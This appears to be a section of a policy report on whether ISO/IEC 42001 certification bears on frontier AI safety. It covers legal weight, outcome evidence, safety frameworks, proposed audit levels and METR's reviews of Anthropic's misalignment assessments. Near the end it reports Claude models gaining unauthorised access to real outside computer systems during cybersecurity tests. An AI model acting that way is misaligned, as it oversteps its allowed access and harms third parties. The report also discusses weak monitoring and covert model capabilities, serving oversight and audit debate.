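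Even the European standard, EN 18286, covers only part of the Act. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and a quality management system does not show whether a particular product meets the requirements in the other nine. The request also left out the obligations for general-purpose AI models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for those obligations, but the code does not give a presumption of conformity. Neither their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates nor EN 18286 gives Anthropic or OpenAI that presumption for their general-purpose models.

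Sigman also cautioned that certification does not guarantee compliance with the AI Act, South Korea's AI law or US state laws. The caution is credible because Sigman works for a firm that would sell more audits if certification did guarantee compliance.

### American state laws and the White House accord

Colorado came closest to giving ISO/IEC 42001 direct legal weight. Its original 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions. A company accused of a violation could defend itself if it had found and corrected the problem and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The law named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Because the defence depended on complying with the standard, a certificate would have been useful evidence but not conclusive.

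Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as Dhiman notes, so companies can no longer rely on the original provision. Guides that still cite it as a benefit of certification are out of date. It is unconfirmed whether the replacement contains a similar defence.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001. A developer could cite its certificate in that description, but would still have to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and manages risks from using its models internally. The certificate would help little with either, since the standard sets no such thresholds and the audited system may not cover internal use.

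The White House accord of September 2026 could create more demand for auditors than either state law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

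Whether an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would satisfy the accord is unconfirmed. The timetable suggests that the accord did not simply adopt the existing standard, since the companies would not have needed until January to set control standards they already had. The stated task of monitoring model safety also goes beyond an audit of a management system.

Two firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 complained in November that the accord lacked adequate rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a loophole and asked who would audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an A-LIGN article in Federal News Network, argued that a credible audit market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would profit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but their complaint is still informative. Accreditation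 to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 already comes with rules on competence and impartiality, so requiring it in the accord would have addressed much of their complaint.

### Do certified companies get better results?

Customers and regulators ultimately care about results, and supporters of certification assume that a company with orderly procedures will cause fewer problems. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have much of a record, but researchers have studied older management system standards for decades. Those standards use the same basic method, in which an organisation plans, acts, checks the results and corrects its failures, and outside auditors certify organisations in a similar way.

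*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and wages than the surviving non-adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

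The growth in sales fits the argument that customers value certificates. The injury results are less encouraging, but they are an indirect test because ISO 9001 aims at product quality, not worker safety. Matching also cannot rule out that adopters had better managers from the start, in ways the data did not capture.

Evidence on the environmental standard ISO 14001 is closer to what a regulator would want, since it concerns harm to outsiders. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, analysed more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions, past legal compliance and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no limits of its own, so the study is good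 evidence that a standard for procedures can improve results without prescribing them.

However, an average can hide large differences between certificate holders. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, examined how thoroughly certified American facilities had put ISO 14001 into daily practice. Some used it routinely, while others did much less once they had the certificate. The thorough facilities had better environmental performance. This is a problem for the customer argument because both kinds of facility hold the same certificate, and a buyer cannot easily tell them apart.

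These findings probably carry over best to ordinary problems with AI products, such as wrong answers, privacy leaks and neglected complaints. These occur often enough for a company to count them, look for causes and see whether its corrections work, much as a factory does with defects or emissions. The older studies are a much weaker guide to rare and severe harms, where a company may get no warning from smaller failures. The facilities Potoski and Prakash studied also operated under binding pollution laws, with government inspectors and penalties. Certification may work less well where comparable laws are weak or absent.

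There appears to be no published outcome study of ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Researchers would struggle to carry one out because they have no complete list of certified companies to sample from and no good measure of results. Levine and Toffel could use records of workplace injuries, and Potoski and Prakash could use the emissions that American facilities must report to the government, but AI companies publish no comparable count of the harm their systems cause.

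A small experiment shows how assessment can improve an AI system when the criteria are technical. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt a model that reads facial expressions for an interactive film and assessed it with a detailed catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The original data contained too little information on age and ethnicity to show whether the model treated groups fairly. After the researchers changed the data and improved the model, it was more accurate and performed more evenly across groups. Their tests also revealed reliability problems that a document review alone could have missed.

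In the experiment, the researchers assessed their own system on only two of the Fraunhofer catalogue's six dimensions, so it is a demonstration and not a measure of how well certification works in general. Because the catalogue covers the technical properties of a particular system, the experiment is also only weak evidence about audits of a management system.

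## The dispute over whether certification bears on frontier model safety

Critics mainly argue that a certificate shows that a company has a process for deciding about risk, but that a company can follow a good process and still reach a dangerous decision. For example, a developer might train a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company has named someone to assess that risk, kept the assessment on file, and had management accept the remaining risk and approve the release, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might find nothing wrong. The certificate might even do harm if customers or officials take it as a sign that the models are safe and press less hard for tests of the models themselves.

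Supporters can accept the example and still defend the certificate, because a company that has to justify its decisions to outsiders is probably less likely to overlook a danger.

### Procedures and model behaviour

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) point out in *CEDAR-42001* that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not validate the technical safety or security of the AI a company manages. They write about AI that controls physical machines, such as autonomous vehicles, but the limit comes from the standard and applies equally to language models.

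The three researchers also tried to show how weak a company's practices can be and still pass an audit. They broke clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 audit questions and answered them for an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. Besides the usual audit finding, they scored each practice on five dimensions, including whether the company used, monitored and improved it. They found that 89.9% of the answers conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those reached their category of high assurance. Under other definitions of the category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. The exercise illustrates that a practice can satisfy the standard without being strong enough for the danger it is meant to control. Because the researchers invented both the company and the scoring rules, the figures do not show how common weak practices are among real certificate holders.

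Certification bodies express similar reservations. In the FAQ of *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, ERM CVS tells customers that certification "does not guarantee specific AI performance outcomes" but does show that a company assesses its risks and has a way to respond when its AI misbehaves. EY CertifyPoint (2026) went further on the certificate it reissued in July for Google Cloud's quality management system. It cited the limits of sampling and stated that the certificate was not meant to express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

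That certificate is for ISO 9001. EY CertifyPoint (2025) put the same sentence on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for Google, so it seems to be the firm's standard wording, but it is unconfirmed whether Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate includes it. A-LIGN (2025) confirmed on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the software company Automation Anywhere that the company "has a Management System according to ISO/IEC 42001" for a stated scope. This wording describes the company's organisation, not how its models behave.

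The disclaimer supports the critics less than it appears to. Accountants use "assurance" as a technical term for a formal opinion given under professional standards. EY CertifyPoint's ISO 9001 certificate refers readers to a separate assurance report by Ernst & Young LLP on the same subject. The firm may mainly have wanted to distinguish its certificate from that kind of report and limit its liability. Even so, a buyer who treats such a certificate as proof of good performance is reading more into it than the issuer claims.

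Certified companies themselves sometimes come close to implying that their products or services are certified. When Google Cloud announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it told customers that the certificate gave them further assurance that its AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". According to NABCB's checklist, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to bind their clients by contract not to imply that a product or service is certified. Google's statement doesn't go that far, but a customer could easily read it to mean that the services are certified.

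Researchers could test whether better procedures lead to safer models by running the same safety tests on a developer's models before and after certification, and on models from similar uncertified developers. No such comparison appears to exist, and with so few frontier developers, it would be hard to separate the effect of certification from general changes in how companies train their models.

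### Thresholds and who can change them

Frontier developers already have policies that deal more directly with dangerous models. These frontier safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and set out what the company will do if a model acquires them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It concentrates on ISO 31000, a general standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, and does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail. The comparison is still relevant because audit teams are expected to know ISO/IEC 23894 under ISO/IEC 42006.

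Developers' frontier safety frameworks are far more specific than ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs deeper tests if it finds them. Meta's framework links its risk thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold a model, or release it. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such thresholds or conditions for halting development, and Google Cloud notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A certification auditor must check that the company has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for, so a developer that judged a biological-weapons test necessary and never ran it could receive a nonconformity. If the developer's assessment did not call for the test, the auditor would have much less basis for issuing one.

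But the frameworks are weak in some areas where the standards are strong. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers rarely explain why they chose a particular threshold, or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation, by contrast, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Many of the frameworks also start from a fixed list of risks, whereas the standards require a company to search for new ones. Most frameworks do not make clear whether the people in charge have enough staff and money. Auditors of management systems are used to asking about such things, and could ask a developer who approved a threshold, on what evidence, and who has the time to run the tests.

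The critics' better argument is that the company can change the rules it is audited against. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited this decision.

ISO/IEC 42001 would not have forbidden Anthropic from changing its commitments, since nothing in the standard requires a company to make them. If the commitments were part of the certified management system, Anthropic would have had to document the change, have management approve it and reconsider the risks. The auditors would have had to review the change at the next surveillance audit. They could have objected to a missing approval or an outdated risk assessment, but not to the decision itself.

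Certification can help hold a company to a promise, but only until the company withdraws it. If Anthropic had ignored a required pause while its commitments were in force and in scope, the auditors would have had grounds for a nonconformity, but they would have had none after the February change.

The same applies to thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's scaling policy, its frontier safety framework. The changes include updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

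All this assumes that the certified system includes the scaling policy, which is unconfirmed. Schellman's report on its first audit after February 2026 would show whether the auditors looked at the policy and, if so, what they asked about the lost commitments.

### Products, models and the whole company

A sound finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error, which occurs when someone examines a partial or simplified unit, such as a single component, and treats the result as establishing the risk of the whole system or organisation. They argue that risk comes from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

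The certificate Patil described covers four AWS services, and the auditors may have been entirely right that AWS manages them well. A reader would make an abstraction error by concluding that Amazon is also careful when it trains a new frontier model or lets its own staff use one before release.

ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for these audits, requires the certification body to ensure that the company's risk assessment covers the points where the certified system depends on services or activities outside it. An auditor of Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers, could therefore ask what AWS finds out about a model before offering it to customers. Companies also may not imply that a certificate covers activities outside its scope. These rules make a narrow certificate more useful, but they do not extend the audit to the model's training.

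Model tests can lead to the same error. Brundage and colleagues consider even rigorous evaluations insufficient if they cover only the model itself. For example, a test might show that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but not whether a thief could copy the model and remove its safeguards.

They propose frontier AI audits instead, in which outside experts verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. To show how much confidence an audit deserves, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

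- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for frontier AI.
- At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

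Auditors need more access for audits of a higher level or wider scope. This access can include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company might show some material only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is hard to place on this scale because its auditors read governance records and interview staff, which many model evaluators do not, but may never see the model's internals. A certified company may also go a year between audits, which is longer than the paper recommends. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and want new releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews.

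Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from greater demand for such audits. Their point about partial evidence does not depend on that interest. Developers could largely answer it for their own certificates by publishing the exact scope, saying whether it includes training and the internal use of unreleased models, and listing the kinds of evidence the auditors saw.

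### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviews by METR, a research organisation that evaluates risks from frontier models, show what a more direct examination can find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, catastrophic harm was unlikely from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The argument rested on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

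The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

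A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. It drew on much greater access to Anthropic's information and examined the danger that AI would speed up AI research.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | METR, October 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the management system meet the standard? | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | Is the risk from automated research low? |
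| Access | Interviews, observation and a sample of records | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
| Conclusion | The system conforms | Probably, but the report is inadequate to rule out misalignment | Yes, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |
| Published reasoning | Normally none | A written review | A written review |
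| Limits on publication | Client information is confidential | Anthropic could veto or redact, but made no redactions | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

METR's October review was in some respects shallower than a certification audit. METR worked only from Anthropic's report and called its review "relatively lightweight", whereas certification auditors talk to staff and inspect records. The review is more informative about frontier risk mainly because METR asked about that risk and published its reasons. Unlike a certificate, a published review can convey that a company is probably right but has not proved its case.

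METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A certification body could normally disclose such a criticism only if its client consented or the law required it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that passed easily from one that first had to correct several major nonconformities.

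METR's independence is disputed. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only such authority as Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Certification bodies have more formal rules on conflicts of interest, although the companies they audit pay them. METR partly makes up for its less formal rules by publishing its reasoning, which readers can judge for themselves. Certification is also voluntary, so it does not solve the problem of authority.

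Comparing the findings of both kinds of reviewer for the same period would be revealing. If Schellman's auditors had noticed the monitoring weaknesses that worried METR, the certificate would be much more relevant to frontier safety than critics allow. If monitoring was in scope and the auditors missed those weaknesses, that would support the critics.

### Adding technical audits to certification

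An intermediate view is that certification is a useful base but technical audits must be added to it. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, wrote that ISO/IEC 42001 is "answering a different question" from an audit of a particular AI system. A company with excellent documentation might still use a hiring model that produces biased results, which a management system audit would not catch. Brown's firm, BABL AI, trains and certifies algorithm auditors, so it has an interest in technical audits, but Brown also called management system audits "incredibly valuable".

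For the technical part, Brown recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for formal opinions on matters other than past financial results. The auditor needs a specific claim and suitable criteria to judge it by. "The system is fair" is too vague, but an auditor could check a claim that a hiring model's selection rates for different groups vary by no more than a stated amount.

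Few criteria exist for auditing how AI systems behave. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend content. According to Brown, the audit firms could handle questions about procedures but largely lacked criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to develop its own. Language models are also difficult to audit because their answers vary from one run to the next, and auditors have not agreed how many to sample. These problems weaken any proposal to replace certification with technical audits straight away.

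Supporters of certification can also reply that model tests miss organisational failures. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. Surve and colleagues write that the software did not track the pedestrian's position and chose an unsafe manoeuvre, and that remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also faulted how the company communicated and reported the incident. Better software tests might have revealed the technical faults, but not the poor reporting.

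Anthropic has had an organisational failure during model testing. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environment to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

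Supporters could fairly point out that ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for supplier relationships, and that an auditor might have asked who checked the partner's test environments. But certification did not prevent the fourth case, which dates from January 2026, a year after Anthropic announced its certificate. The testing may have been outside the certificate's scope. The incidents also raise the question of why Claude went on to break into real systems, which no check of suppliers could answer.

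A public record of serious AI incidents would help show how much each kind of audit could prevent. For each incident, it would have to include the technical and organisational causes, whether the activity was within a certificate's scope, and what auditors and model testers had found beforehand.
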